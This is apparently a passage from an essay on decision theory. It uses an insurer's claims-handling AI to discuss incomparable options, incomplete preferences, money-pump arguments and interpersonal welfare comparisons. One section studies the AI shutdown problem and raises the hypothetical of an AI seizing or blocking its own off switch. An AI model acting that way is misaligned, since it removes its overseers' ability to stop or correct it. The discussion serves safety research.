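Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that engineers judge an AI by standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant. They think everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. Different systems would follow different standards, so nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

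They also distinguish people's overall preferences from their judgements about a particular norm. One of the insurer's shareholders might prefer C because it earns the most, yet agree that an honest claims handler would not dispute a claim she knew was valid. The shareholder's answer would favour C if engineers asked which policy she wanted, but would count against C if they asked how a claims handler should behave.

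Suppose policyholders and shareholders agree that a claims handler must investigate honestly, pay every claim she finds valid and give reasons when she refuses one. (The law already imposes some duties of this kind.) Profit would then be no reason to dispute a valid claim, although the insurer could still try to earn more by changing its prices or selling different contracts. This agreement would rule out C without the two groups having to decide how many dollars a paid claim is worth. It would also rule out B and D if they save money by knowingly underpaying. A would be acceptable if it fails to pay 10% of valid claims in full only because of honest mistakes.

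The norm would leave other trade-offs open, because a claims handler often cannot tell whether a claim is valid. Two AIs could both investigate honestly, yet one might pay unless it found clear signs of fraud while the other asked for more documents. The first would pay more fraudulent claims, which might raise other policyholders' premiums, and the second would make honest people wait longer. The norm also does not determine how to read an ambiguous contract, or whose claim to handle first after a flood.

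Wang objects that norms for a role can themselves make options incomparable, so the blockage problem returns. The two AIs are an example. A good claims handler should be both prompt and careful, and the stakeholders may have no exact rate for trading promptness against care.

A supporter of role norms can reply that a norm need not rank everything it permits. A claims handler who meets the agreed standards of speed and care has done her job, even if another handler who also meets them would have balanced the two differently. Stakeholders may also find it easier to agree on what is unacceptable than on a complete ranking.

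But a norm that only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones does not capture some improvements. A and A+ could both meet the standards for a claims handler, and the insurer would still have a good reason to switch to A+ if it became available. To explain why, supporters of role norms have to let the insurer compare the permitted policies and reject any that another dominates.

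## Whether unrankable options are real or only hard to judge

The case for undominated sets and much of the case against optimality depend on the executive being right that A and C are unranked. If one is better, "optimal" keeps its ordinary meaning and the insurer just doesn't know which one it is. The best-known argument that some options really are unranked uses the small-improvement test as a proof.

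### The argument, premise by premise

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, set out the argument in order to reject it. For the insurer, it has three premises:

1. A is not better than C, and C is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, it follows that A and C are not equally good either, so neither is at least as good as the other. The small-improvement test relies on the same assumption. A few philosophers reject transitivity, but most people on both sides of this dispute accept it.

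Premise 2 is hard to doubt, because A+ pays the same claims as A and earns more. Premises 1 and 3 have weaker support, because they rest on the executive comparing the policies and finding neither better. C could be better than A without her seeing it. Suppose a single weight w on claims is correct, but she doesn't know what it is.

| Correct weight | A | A+ | C | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
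| 0.48 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 1, because C is better than A |
| 0.50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 3, because A+ is better than C |
| 0.52 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 49.2 | 1 and 3 |

No weight makes both premises true. Premise 1 is true only if the weight is exactly 0.5, so an executive who believes there is a correct weight should think the premise is almost certainly false. She can say only that she cannot tell which policy is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading to Forrester (2022), who holds that options may seem unrankable only because people know too little about them.

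This reading faces a difficulty because the executive already has both figures for each policy. She could be missing only the correct weight, and it is hard to say what would make 0.52 correct and 0.48 a mistake. Dorr and colleagues reply that every vague word raises the same puzzle. If every career is either good or not good, then at some point one cent of salary must separate a good career from one that isn't, which sounds just as incredible.

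### The case from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues argue that the meaning of comparative words rules out incomparability. People readily infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, this inference would be a mistake.

Their stronger argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. Suppose a line of policies starts with bad ones and ends with good ones, alternating between generous policies like A and profitable ones like C, and each is incomparable with its neighbours. Somewhere in the line, a policy that isn't good stands next to one that is. By the principle, the good one is better, so the two are comparable. A defender of incomparability could make an exception for that pair, but the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and so on, and each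 would require another exception. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects the arguments from this principle.

Dorr and colleagues think that "better" is vague, and that people who say neither option is better usually mean that neither is definitely better. They do not claim that the executive is overlooking a simple fact. In the table, if the meaning of "better" doesn't settle which of the three weights to use, premises 1 and 3 are each true at some weight, so neither is definitely false. But they are never true together, so the argument as a whole definitely fails. On some theories of vagueness, a precise boundary exists but nobody can know it, so this reading is also a form of ignorance.

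Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument would rule out too many ordinary claims that two things are equally good. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant could object that one more term of teaching would have improved the first CV without obviously making it better than the second, so the two were never equal. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people use "equally good" loosely until someone draws attention to a small difference.

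Their thesis is about the ordinary meaning of words, and they don't object to technical terms that work differently. The insurer's board can still define "better" as "scores higher at every weight we accept", which leaves A and C unranked. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr and colleagues also argue that everyone has complete preferences and that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. They acknowledge that some readers will take these conclusions as reasons to reject their starting point.

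### Broome's collapsing argument

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose A and C are incomparable, and A's profit rises a dollar at a time. At some point, A becomes better than C. For a board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, this happens when A has gained exactly $20m. Such a sharp boundary is hard to believe. It seems more plausible that for some versions of A, it is vague whether they are better than C.

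Broome's "collapsing principle" rules out borderline versions of A. It holds that if C is not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than C, then x is better than C. C was not better than A before the improvements, so it is not better than any borderline version of A. The principle then implies that every borderline version is better than C, and so is not borderline after all. Either the boundary between the versions that are better than C and those that are not is perfectly sharp, or A and C were never incomparable. Broome concludes that there is no incomparability.

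Dorr and colleagues agree with his conclusion but give a counterexample to his principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is certainly no lighter than the original bronze and no heavier than the original bronze and crown together. But it is vague whether it is heavier than the original bronze, and whether it is lighter than the two together. Applying the principle to each comparison implies that the statue is both, as if only part of the crown belonged to it. Philosophers have proposed revised principles, but these are also controversial.

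### Parity and permissible rankings

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument, but thinks that such options can be on a par rather than incomparable. Her "chaining argument", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and a series of slightly better sculptors connects the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small difference of a single kind cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

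For the insurer, the series could start with a policy that pays 30% of claims and earns $10m, which is clearly worse than C. Raising the share of claims paid one percentage point at a time turns this policy into A, so under Chang's rule A and C would be comparable. But this argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else. The board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 breaks Chang's rule when the share of claims paid rises above 70%. Below that level, C scores higher at every weight, but above it, which policy scores higher depends on the weight.

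Hájek and Rabinowicz, in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the set of preference rankings that a reasonable person may hold. On Rabinowicz's earlier approach, one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, one director may prefer A and another C without either being mistaken.

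Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for degrees, so that one option can be nearly better than another. The share of the range in which a policy scores higher roughly illustrates this. A beats B in about 69% of the range and C in 50%, so A comes closer to being better than B than to being better than C. But these shares depend on the scale used for the range. If the board spreads its range evenly over dollars per percentage point, from $0.67m to $1.5m, A beats C in 60% of it. The 50% therefore reflects how the board described its uncertainty as well as how the policies compare.

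Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's definitions. If the permissible weights ran from 0.5 to 0.6, A and C would tie at 0.5 and A would rank higher at every other weight. Everyone would have to rank A at least as high as C, but nobody would have to prefer it. By the definitions, A would then be at least as good as C, and C would not be at least as good as A, yet A would not be better. Rabinowicz accepts this result. He could avoid it by calling A better whenever A is at least as good as C but C is not at least as good as A.

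### What each reading implies for action

The readings give a claims AI different reasons for the same hesitation.

| Reading | How A and C compare | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they tie, but nobody knows which | Investigate, then act on its best estimate |
| Vagueness | One is better or they tie, but it is indefinite which | Adopt a more precise standard |
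| Parity | They stand in a fourth relation | Choose either and commit to it |
| Permissible rankings | People may reasonably prefer either | Adopt any permissible ranking |
| Incomparability | No positive relation holds | Choose either, if choosing a maximal option is enough |

The last row is disputed. Chang holds that a rational choice requires some positive relation between the options, so she would say that no choice between incomparable policies can be objectively rational.

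Some choices are the same on most of these readings, provided the AI compares whole plans. The insurer can adapt a puzzle that Caspar Hare devised in 2010. Let C+ be C with $2m more profit. Plan X runs A+ if a coin lands heads and C+ if it lands tails. Plan Y runs C on heads and A on tails. The executive cannot rank A+ against C, or C+ against A, so she cannot rank the two plans' results however the coin lands. But each plan gives even chances of the two kinds of policy, and X always includes an extra $2m. Hare concludes that she should choose X. Its expected score is higher at every weight, so she needn't know whether one weight is correct or several are permissible. An AI that compared only the results of each toss would miss this reason to choose X.

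### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have tested whether people's preferences have gaps. This question is narrower than the philosophical one, since someone may have no preference between two options even if one is better.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online for their main sample and asked each person to compare 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. The gambles paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from these answers, excluding the "don't know" pairs, and use the estimate to choose a gamble for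 them.

In total, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only in about 3% of all comparisons. Participants rarely confused "don't know" with indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti paired a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People also answered "don't know" for pairs that differed more than the ones they ranked equally, much as A differs from C.

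Uncertainty about the odds explained little of why people reported gaps in their preferences. Among people unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti then gave new participants the exact odds, and 37% still reported a gap. But the experiment could not distinguish a real gap from a ranking that someone has but cannot identify, because the answer "I don't know how I rank" them fits both. In another group, 36% gave this answer when two gambles differed only in amounts hidden from them, so people also give it when they simply lack information.

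Participants also compared the same gambles without the "don't know" or "same" options. When they ranked one gamble higher with those options available, they chose the other gamble without those options 14% of the time, and 95% of participants did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of, because reversals were most common for the pairs that others said they couldn't rank. But a single mistake was enough to put someone in the 95%, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that errors or changing tastes may explain some reversals.

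Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied people's willingness to let chance decide. Someone who cannot rank two options may accept a coin toss, but so may someone who is indifferent or who wants to hedge against unknown odds. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices that were inconsistent with the combination of complete preferences and "certainty independence", the assumption that mixing two options with the same sure payoff never changes their ranking. Either assumption could be false, so they designed a second experiment to distinguish between them. Their 2015 working paper had already attributed the behaviour of about half their subjects to incomplete preferences and ruled out mistakes and regret aversion. In that account, however, preferences are incomplete because the odds are uncertain, whereas the insurer's executive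 knows what each policy will do.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identified the choices that could result from broad classes of complete preferences, and counted any other choices as evidence of incomplete preferences. Many choices that violated standard expected utility theory were also inconsistent with these broader classes. They conclude that people randomize because of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Their method therefore addresses the main alternative explanations, though it too concerns choices under uncertainty.

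The laboratory experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* used options without risk and let people select several options, which helps to identify indifference. The choices of nearly 60% of subjects fit one of three models well. Because the models cover indifference as well as options people cannot rank, this is not the share of people with incomplete preferences.

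*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. For most of those who deferred, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than complete ones. But it also found some evidence that people who had to choose learned their preferences through introspection, without new information, and so became more consistent. At least some gaps in people's preferences may therefore close with practice.

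### What would settle the question

The insurer could ask its directors to study the policies separately and repeat the small-improvement test over several months. If their ranges all narrowed towards 0.52, that would support the ignorance reading, and A would be best. If the ranges stopped narrowing although the directors had every relevant fact, that would support the view that the gap is real, but it would not prove it, because the correct weight might be impossible to discover. No such test could easily distinguish vagueness from incomparability, since a director would hesitate in the same way under either, so that dispute depends on arguments about logic and language.

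If the ignorance reading is right and the directors cannot narrow their range, they still know that neither B nor D is the best policy, but they cannot tell which of A and C is.

Averaging over the possible weights doesn't solve the problem either. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, A and C both average 50. When each policy's total value is converted into dollars, A averages about $102.5m and C about $100.8m. When it is converted into percentage points of claims, A averages about 100.3 and C about 101.9. The averages differ because each conversion changes how much the result at each weight counts. To rank A and C by averaging, the directors would also need to know which scale is correct.

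If the directors believe that a correct ranking exists, they have a reason to pay for research and to choose a policy they can reverse, because they may later discover that they chose wrongly. If they believe that no correct ranking exists, more research may never let them rank A against C, and they need another way to choose.

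## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Defenders of a single optimum argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can accept a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Suppose A+ were available after all, the insurer's AI were running it, and the AI could switch to any policy that its preferences don't rule out. A software vendor offers to replace A+ with C. The AI ranks neither above the other, so it may accept. The vendor then offers to replace C with A, another unranked pair, and the AI may accept again. It now runs A, which pays the same share of claims as A+ but earns $2m a year less.

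Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. It is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems sensible by itself but the series serves the person badly.

The AI's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. The buyer of Christmas ornaments is in a worse position because her preferences run in a circle. She will pay a little to exchange box 1 for box 3, box 3 for box 2, and box 2 for box 1, because she prefers each new box to the one she gives up. Following her preferences leaves her with her original box and less money. The AI could have kept A+, or stopped at C, without acting against any preference. The vendor's money pump therefore shows only that an agent with gaps in its preferences might lose if it chooses carelessly. An argument that the gaps themselves are irrational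 would have to rule out those two options.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to try to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. Gustafsson relies on a principle of precaution. Suppose someone can have x for certain or go on to a later choice where she might permissibly end up with either a slightly worse version of x or something she doesn't prefer to x. The principle requires her to take x.

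Given this principle, a money pump can make exploitation unavoidable for the insurer. Let A− and C− be A and C, each with $2m less profit. The executive starts with A+ and keeps it if she declines four offers in a row.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs A | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | runs A− | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | runs C | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | runs C− | keeps A+ |

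She reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 she cannot rank C− against A+, so she might take either. At offer 3 she can accept C, or go on and end up with either C− or A+. She doesn't prefer A+ to C, so precaution requires her to accept C. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A− and C, which she cannot rank, so she might take either. At offer 1 she can accept A, or go on and end up with either A− or C. Precaution again requires her to accept. She gives up $2m a year that she could have kept by declining every offer.

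The weak point is the precaution principle, which treats the executive's own later choice as a hazard she cannot control. That is reasonable if she cannot foresee which permitted option she will pick. But if she knows that she would never take C− after declining C, she can safely decline all four offers. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against preferential gaps need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences.

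### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that a money-pump argument proves nothing without substantive assumptions, and thinks that a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false. An agent can adopt a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the insurer's AI may still swap A+ for C, but it will then refuse A because A is worse than the A+ it gave up.

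The rule makes choices depend on history. It allows an AI that has always run C to swap it for A, but forbids the swap if the AI gave up A+ to get C, even though the offer is the same. Gustafsson's arguments assume what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. This is somewhat plausible, since A+ is gone and refusing A will not bring it back. But the AI loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A to C, and the rule uses history only to choose between options that the AI's preferences leave open.

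The rule works only if the insurer records which policies it has turned down. Otherwise, one manager could swap A+ for C, and her successor, who never heard of A+, could swap C for A. Both would have followed the rule, but the insurer would still lose $2m a year.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this kind of reply formally. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow that. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later decision. At each decision the agent does two things:

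1. It finds the plans still open to it that are strongly maximal.
2. Among those, it rejects any plan that was earlier less choiceworthy than another.

Strong maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), rules out every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as one already ruled out. The second step makes a difference only when preferences are not transitive. Suppose the board prefers A+ to A and thinks another policy is exactly as good as A, but has no view about how that policy compares with A+. The board could adopt that policy under ordinary maximality but not under strong maximality.

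When the vendor offers to replace C with A, both policies pass the first step because they are unranked. The second step rejects A because C was acceptable at the start and A was not, since A+ was better. An AI that follows the rule through the four offers in the table ends with either A+ or C, and nothing on the list is better than either. Petersen's proof that such an agent's preferences never force it into a loss is consistent with Gustafsson's pump, because the precaution principle forces the loss in that pump.

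The theorems assume that preferences are Suzumura consistent: if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is never better than the first. They do not assume that preferences are complete or transitive. When chance is involved, Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as events unfold, and that it values a plan by its expected utility under each function in a multi-utility representation. He uses precise probabilities throughout.

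Petersen considers naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. A naive planner chooses afresh at each decision among the plans that remain. For this planner, the theorem also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards. Strong maximality alone does not protect it, but the two-step rule does, even without the extra condition on probabilities. A resolute planner picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. Petersen gives no formal proof for this case, because a resolute planner by definition never follows a plan that looked worse from the beginning. His paper on dynamic choice without completeness is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

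### Whether the gaps survive

Avoiding losses this way might require an agent to start behaving as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls "trammelling". This worries researchers who hope that gaps in an AI's preferences will help solve the shutdown problem, the problem of building a useful AI that does not interfere with its own off switch. Thornley proposes giving an AI no preference between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no reason to influence the switch. The proposal would fail if these gaps closed as the AI became more capable.

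*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues the opposing case. Its example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. As with A+, A and C, no utility function can represent these preferences. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth suggests that if the members of a committee representing such preferences would make deals that led it to act as though the preferences were more complete, a single agent with the same preferences would commit itself to acting that way too. He adds that he has not worked out the mathematics.

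The insurer example shows why such deals are attractive. As in the earlier comparison of motor and home insurance, an AI wastes money if it pays more for a percentage point of claims in one line of business than in another. An AI that makes each decision separately can do this while staying within the board's range of values, but one that compares whole plans will avoid it. If it has many opportunities to gain one point, every undominated plan includes all those that cost less than some cut-off and none that cost more. The AI then looks to an observer like one that maximizes a weighted sum.

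Wentworth makes this kind of objection in general terms. In his view, the agent somehow picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to the start. An AI that picked a plan in which nobody presses its off switch might then stop people from pressing it.

Petersen replies that an agent's choice does not reveal which other options it would have accepted. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule still does not prefer hay to water. A new choice can reveal this lack of preference. Suppose the insurer's AI, offered A, A+ and C, sometimes runs A+ and sometimes C. This behaviour fits a model in which the AI is indifferent between A+ and C. But if the AI then chooses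 among A+, C and C+ (C with $2m more profit), the model predicts that it will always run C+, whereas it may run A+.

Another commenter describes an agent that holds A and foresees that it can swap A for C and then C for A+. The agent either passes up a sure gain or makes the first swap in order to reach A+, despite having no preference between A and C. Under Petersen's rule it may end with A+ or C, but not with A, so it always makes the first swap. The insurer's board would want this, but it could be dangerous in an AI with an off switch, because the first swap might mean taking control of the switch. Petersen accepts that his rule doesn't make an AI willing to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds further requirements, and Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would work with them.

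He concedes that some trammelling occurs when an agent discovers options it had never considered. If the AI chooses C over A+ and only later learns that it could swap C for A, it will reliably keep C, although C and A are unranked. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for transitive preferences in cases without chance events. He sorts options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. Under the dominance ranking, the insurer has three classes: A with A+, B with D, and C with C+. The board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 can compare D with both A and C but cannot compare A with C, so its options can't be sorted this way and the limit as it stands doesn't cover it.

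### Pressure on advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers use money-pump arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that developers will work hard to make AI competent and that competent systems avoid sure losses, so advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this reasoning fails.

Nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but this is not a guaranteed loss. Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump argument for completeness. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose and suspects that the argument then works, though he doesn't defend that view in detail.

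He mainly doubts whether immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. A pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. People usually take advantage of one another through fraud, force or superior knowledge, and complete preferences don't protect against these. A dishonest policyholder would find it easier to send the insurer a forged invoice than to arrange a swap of A+ for C and then of C for A. The effort engineers spend on making an AI's preferences immune to pumps could instead improve its ability to detect forgeries. Maximizing expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is also computationally intractable. Bales points out that company boards survive fierce competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one among the insurer's three directors.

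He concludes that the risk of exploitation may still push AI towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that it encounters often and where others are likely to exploit it. This is plausible, but AI could still have gaps in its preferences where nobody can profit from them.

Even if the strong prediction were true, we could infer little from it alone about how an AI behaves. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its behaviour maximizes expected utility if it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like a victim of a money pump. Without limits on what an AI might value, any behaviour fits some utility function.

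### A bonus and a coin toss

Gaps in preferences also cause trouble in a single choice, if the outcome depends on chance. In "Take the Sugar" (2010), Caspar Hare describes two boxes and two unranked prizes. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which box, and one box also gets a small bonus. The chooser knows which box has the bonus but not how the coin landed. The insurer's choice between plans X and Y, described earlier, has the same structure.

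| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | C+ |
| Y | C | A |

However the coin lands, the executive cannot rank the two results. If she reasons state by state, she concludes that she need not prefer X, because she already knows she would not prefer its result. If she looks at each plan's overall prospects, she agrees with Hare that she must choose X, which offers the same chances of the same kinds of policy with $2m added.

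Francis and Gustafsson defend the second way of reasoning against opponents who say that the executive may defer to the judgement she would make with full information. Suppose one plan gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. With full information she would certainly prefer one plan to the other, but before the toss she ought to be indifferent between them. Opponents therefore have to explain why she should defer in Hare's case but not in this one.

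Opponents also say that choosing X will never give her a result she prefers to Y's. Francis and Gustafsson answer that she should compare the results on what she cares about, which is claims and profit. X pays 60 percentage points more of claims on heads and 60 fewer on tails, so the plans are equal on claims overall. X earns $58m less on heads and $62m more on tails, so profit doesn't favour Y overall either.

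They also give a direct argument, using a policy Z that is worse than both A and C on claims and on profit. The executive should not care whether she gets A on heads and Z on tails or the other way round, and the same goes for C and Z. Together with transitivity and the sure-thing principle (that she should ignore any state in which two plans have the same result), this implies that she should not care which side of the coin gives her A and which gives her C. She can therefore exchange Y for a plan that gives A on heads and C on tails, which X beats however the coin lands.

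This reasoning requires rejecting Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. X meets the principle's condition because A+ is better than A. A coin toss between A and C beats B on average claims and matches it on profit, but it fails the condition because neither A nor C is better than B. A board that accepts Negative Dominance can therefore keep B on its list even when the toss is available. Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle as an "overall-ranking fetish" because it gives weight to whether results rank above one another and ignores the reasons for ranking them.

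### What this leaves open

Some money-pump arguments are strong even without assuming completeness. Examples include Gustafsson's pumps for Strong Acyclicity, his name for Suzumura consistency. As Petersen notes, preferences satisfy this condition exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. The condition is close to the one Jeffrey set for rational preferences with gaps, and the insurer's board meets it. To show that the board must also fill its gaps, Gustafsson has to rely on the more doubtful assumptions about precaution and history.

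Even if he is right, the board could choose a weight that favours A or one that favours C, and the vendor could exploit neither AI. The vendor also couldn't exploit an AI that gave claims no weight at all, because avoiding money pumps depends on consistency, and an AI can mistreat policyholders consistently. Hare's case gives the executive a reason to take the extra $2m, but no reason to prefer A to C. To justify that preference, she needs a view about how much policyholders' losses count against shareholders' gains.

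## Whether different people's gains fit on one scale

A planner needs a common scale to weigh policyholders' losses against shareholders' gains. The insurer's table doesn't provide one, because it lists claims as a percentage and profit in dollars. An engineer could add the two numbers for each policy and pick the highest total, or she could use the max-min rule, which picks the policy whose lower number is highest. Either way, the answer depends on the unit she uses for profit.

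| Unit of profit | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Highest total | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 91 | 59 | 37 | A | C |
| $1m | 100 | 95 | 100 | A and C tie | B |
| $100,000 | 190 | 455 | 730 | C | A |

Everyone's wealth is the same in each row, but measuring profit in larger units makes the profit figures smaller. This favours A on the totals. It also makes shareholders look like the worse-off group, so max-min favours C.

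### Comparing levels and comparing gains

In work that began in 1970, Sen sorted the rules for combining people's interests by the comparisons they require. Some rules require comparisons of how well off people are, such as whether a claimant is worse off than a shareholder. Others require comparisons of gains and losses, such as whether the claimant would gain more from a payout than the shareholder would lose. To test whether one kind of comparison is enough for a rule, one can change the numbers that represent people's welfare while keeping those comparisons the same, and see whether the rule still gives the same answer.

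Suppose the figures with profit in units of $1m correctly show which group is better off under each policy, but not how large anyone's gains are. Squaring every figure then loses no information, because their order stays the same. Max-min still picks B, but A and C, whose totals were tied, now total 8,200 and 5,800. Taking square roots instead would give C the highest total. A planner who can compare only levels can therefore use max-min but not a sum.

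Now suppose she can compare gains and losses but not levels. Adding 50 to the shareholders' figure under every policy changes no gain or loss. Every policy's total rises by 50, so the order of the totals stays the same. But max-min switches from B to A, because shareholders now look fairly well off even under A.

| What the planner can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | Rules she can use |
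|---|---|---|
| Levels only | Any change that preserves order, the same for everyone | Max-min |
| Gains and losses only | Multiplying everyone's figures by one factor, and adding a separate constant for each person | Sums, weighted or not |
| Both | Multiplying everyone's figures by one factor and adding one constant | Sums, max-min and compromises between them |
| Neither | A separate change for each person | Dominance, majority votes |

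Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, require anyone who adds up welfare to measure each person's gains in a unit common to everyone. Measuring each person's gains separately isn't enough, because Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when a planner knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare those strengths between people. Nash's bargaining solution avoids the need for a common unit, but only by using the outcome the parties would get if they failed to agree.

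The insurer can probably make some level comparisons, since a claimant who cannot pay for treatment is worse off than a shareholder whose dividend falls. Max-min needs only comparisons of this kind, but it is an extreme rule. With profit measured in units of $1m, it would rank a policy that pays 41% of claims and earns $41m above B, even though choosing that policy over B gives up 14 percentage points of claims for an extra $1m of profit.

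Sen also considered planners who can only narrow the exchange rate between two people's gains to a range. They are in the same position as the board with weights from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Whether Harsanyi's weights measure welfare

Harsanyi's theorem seems to produce a sum without requiring any comparison of people's gains. Sen and the economist John Weymark object that the quantities in the sum need not be welfare.

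Suppose a claimant is indifferent between $50,000 for certain and a coin toss between $200,000 and nothing. If her utility is 1 for $200,000 and 0 for nothing, it is 0.5 for $50,000. But this figure reflects both how much good the money would do her and how she feels about risk. Perhaps $50,000 would do her only 40% as much good as $200,000, and she values it as highly as the toss because she dislikes gambling. A planner who adds up such utilities gives more weight to her early gains in welfare than to her later ones, and so would not be maximizing total welfare.

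Weymark's essay *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published 1991) develops the objection in detail. Fleurbaey and Mongin isolate his point that the sum is partly a convention. Suppose a planner ranks policies by u₁ + u₂. If we define v₁ = u₁² and v₂ = u₂², the formula √v₁ + √v₂ ranks every policy exactly as before. The planner's judgements haven't changed, although the new formula appears to favour whichever group has less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only describe how people rank lotteries, so they give no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

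Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. On this view, the claim that $50,000 brings 40% of the benefit of $200,000 has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure benefit, and Harsanyi was free to propose a measure based on choices under risk. She therefore considers the dispute largely semantic. But she sets aside comparisons between people, which the planner still has to make.

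Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen more directly. They imagine an observer who has comparable welfare figures for everyone and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Moving one unit of welfare from shareholders to policyholders leaves the total unchanged, so she is indifferent to the move, however much welfare each group starts with. By Harsanyi's theorem, she also ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the groups' utilities. A unit of welfare must therefore add the same amount to that sum at every level and for both groups, so each group's utility must rise linearly with its welfare. Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions then maximizes a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights.

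This proof depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries. If the claimant's utility is not a linear function of her welfare, the observer cannot extend her ranking without violating one of the conditions. A critic who thinks that many people are like the claimant will reject the assumption.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers another defence of Harsanyi, by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their proposal is inadequate as a normative argument.

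### Money as a common unit

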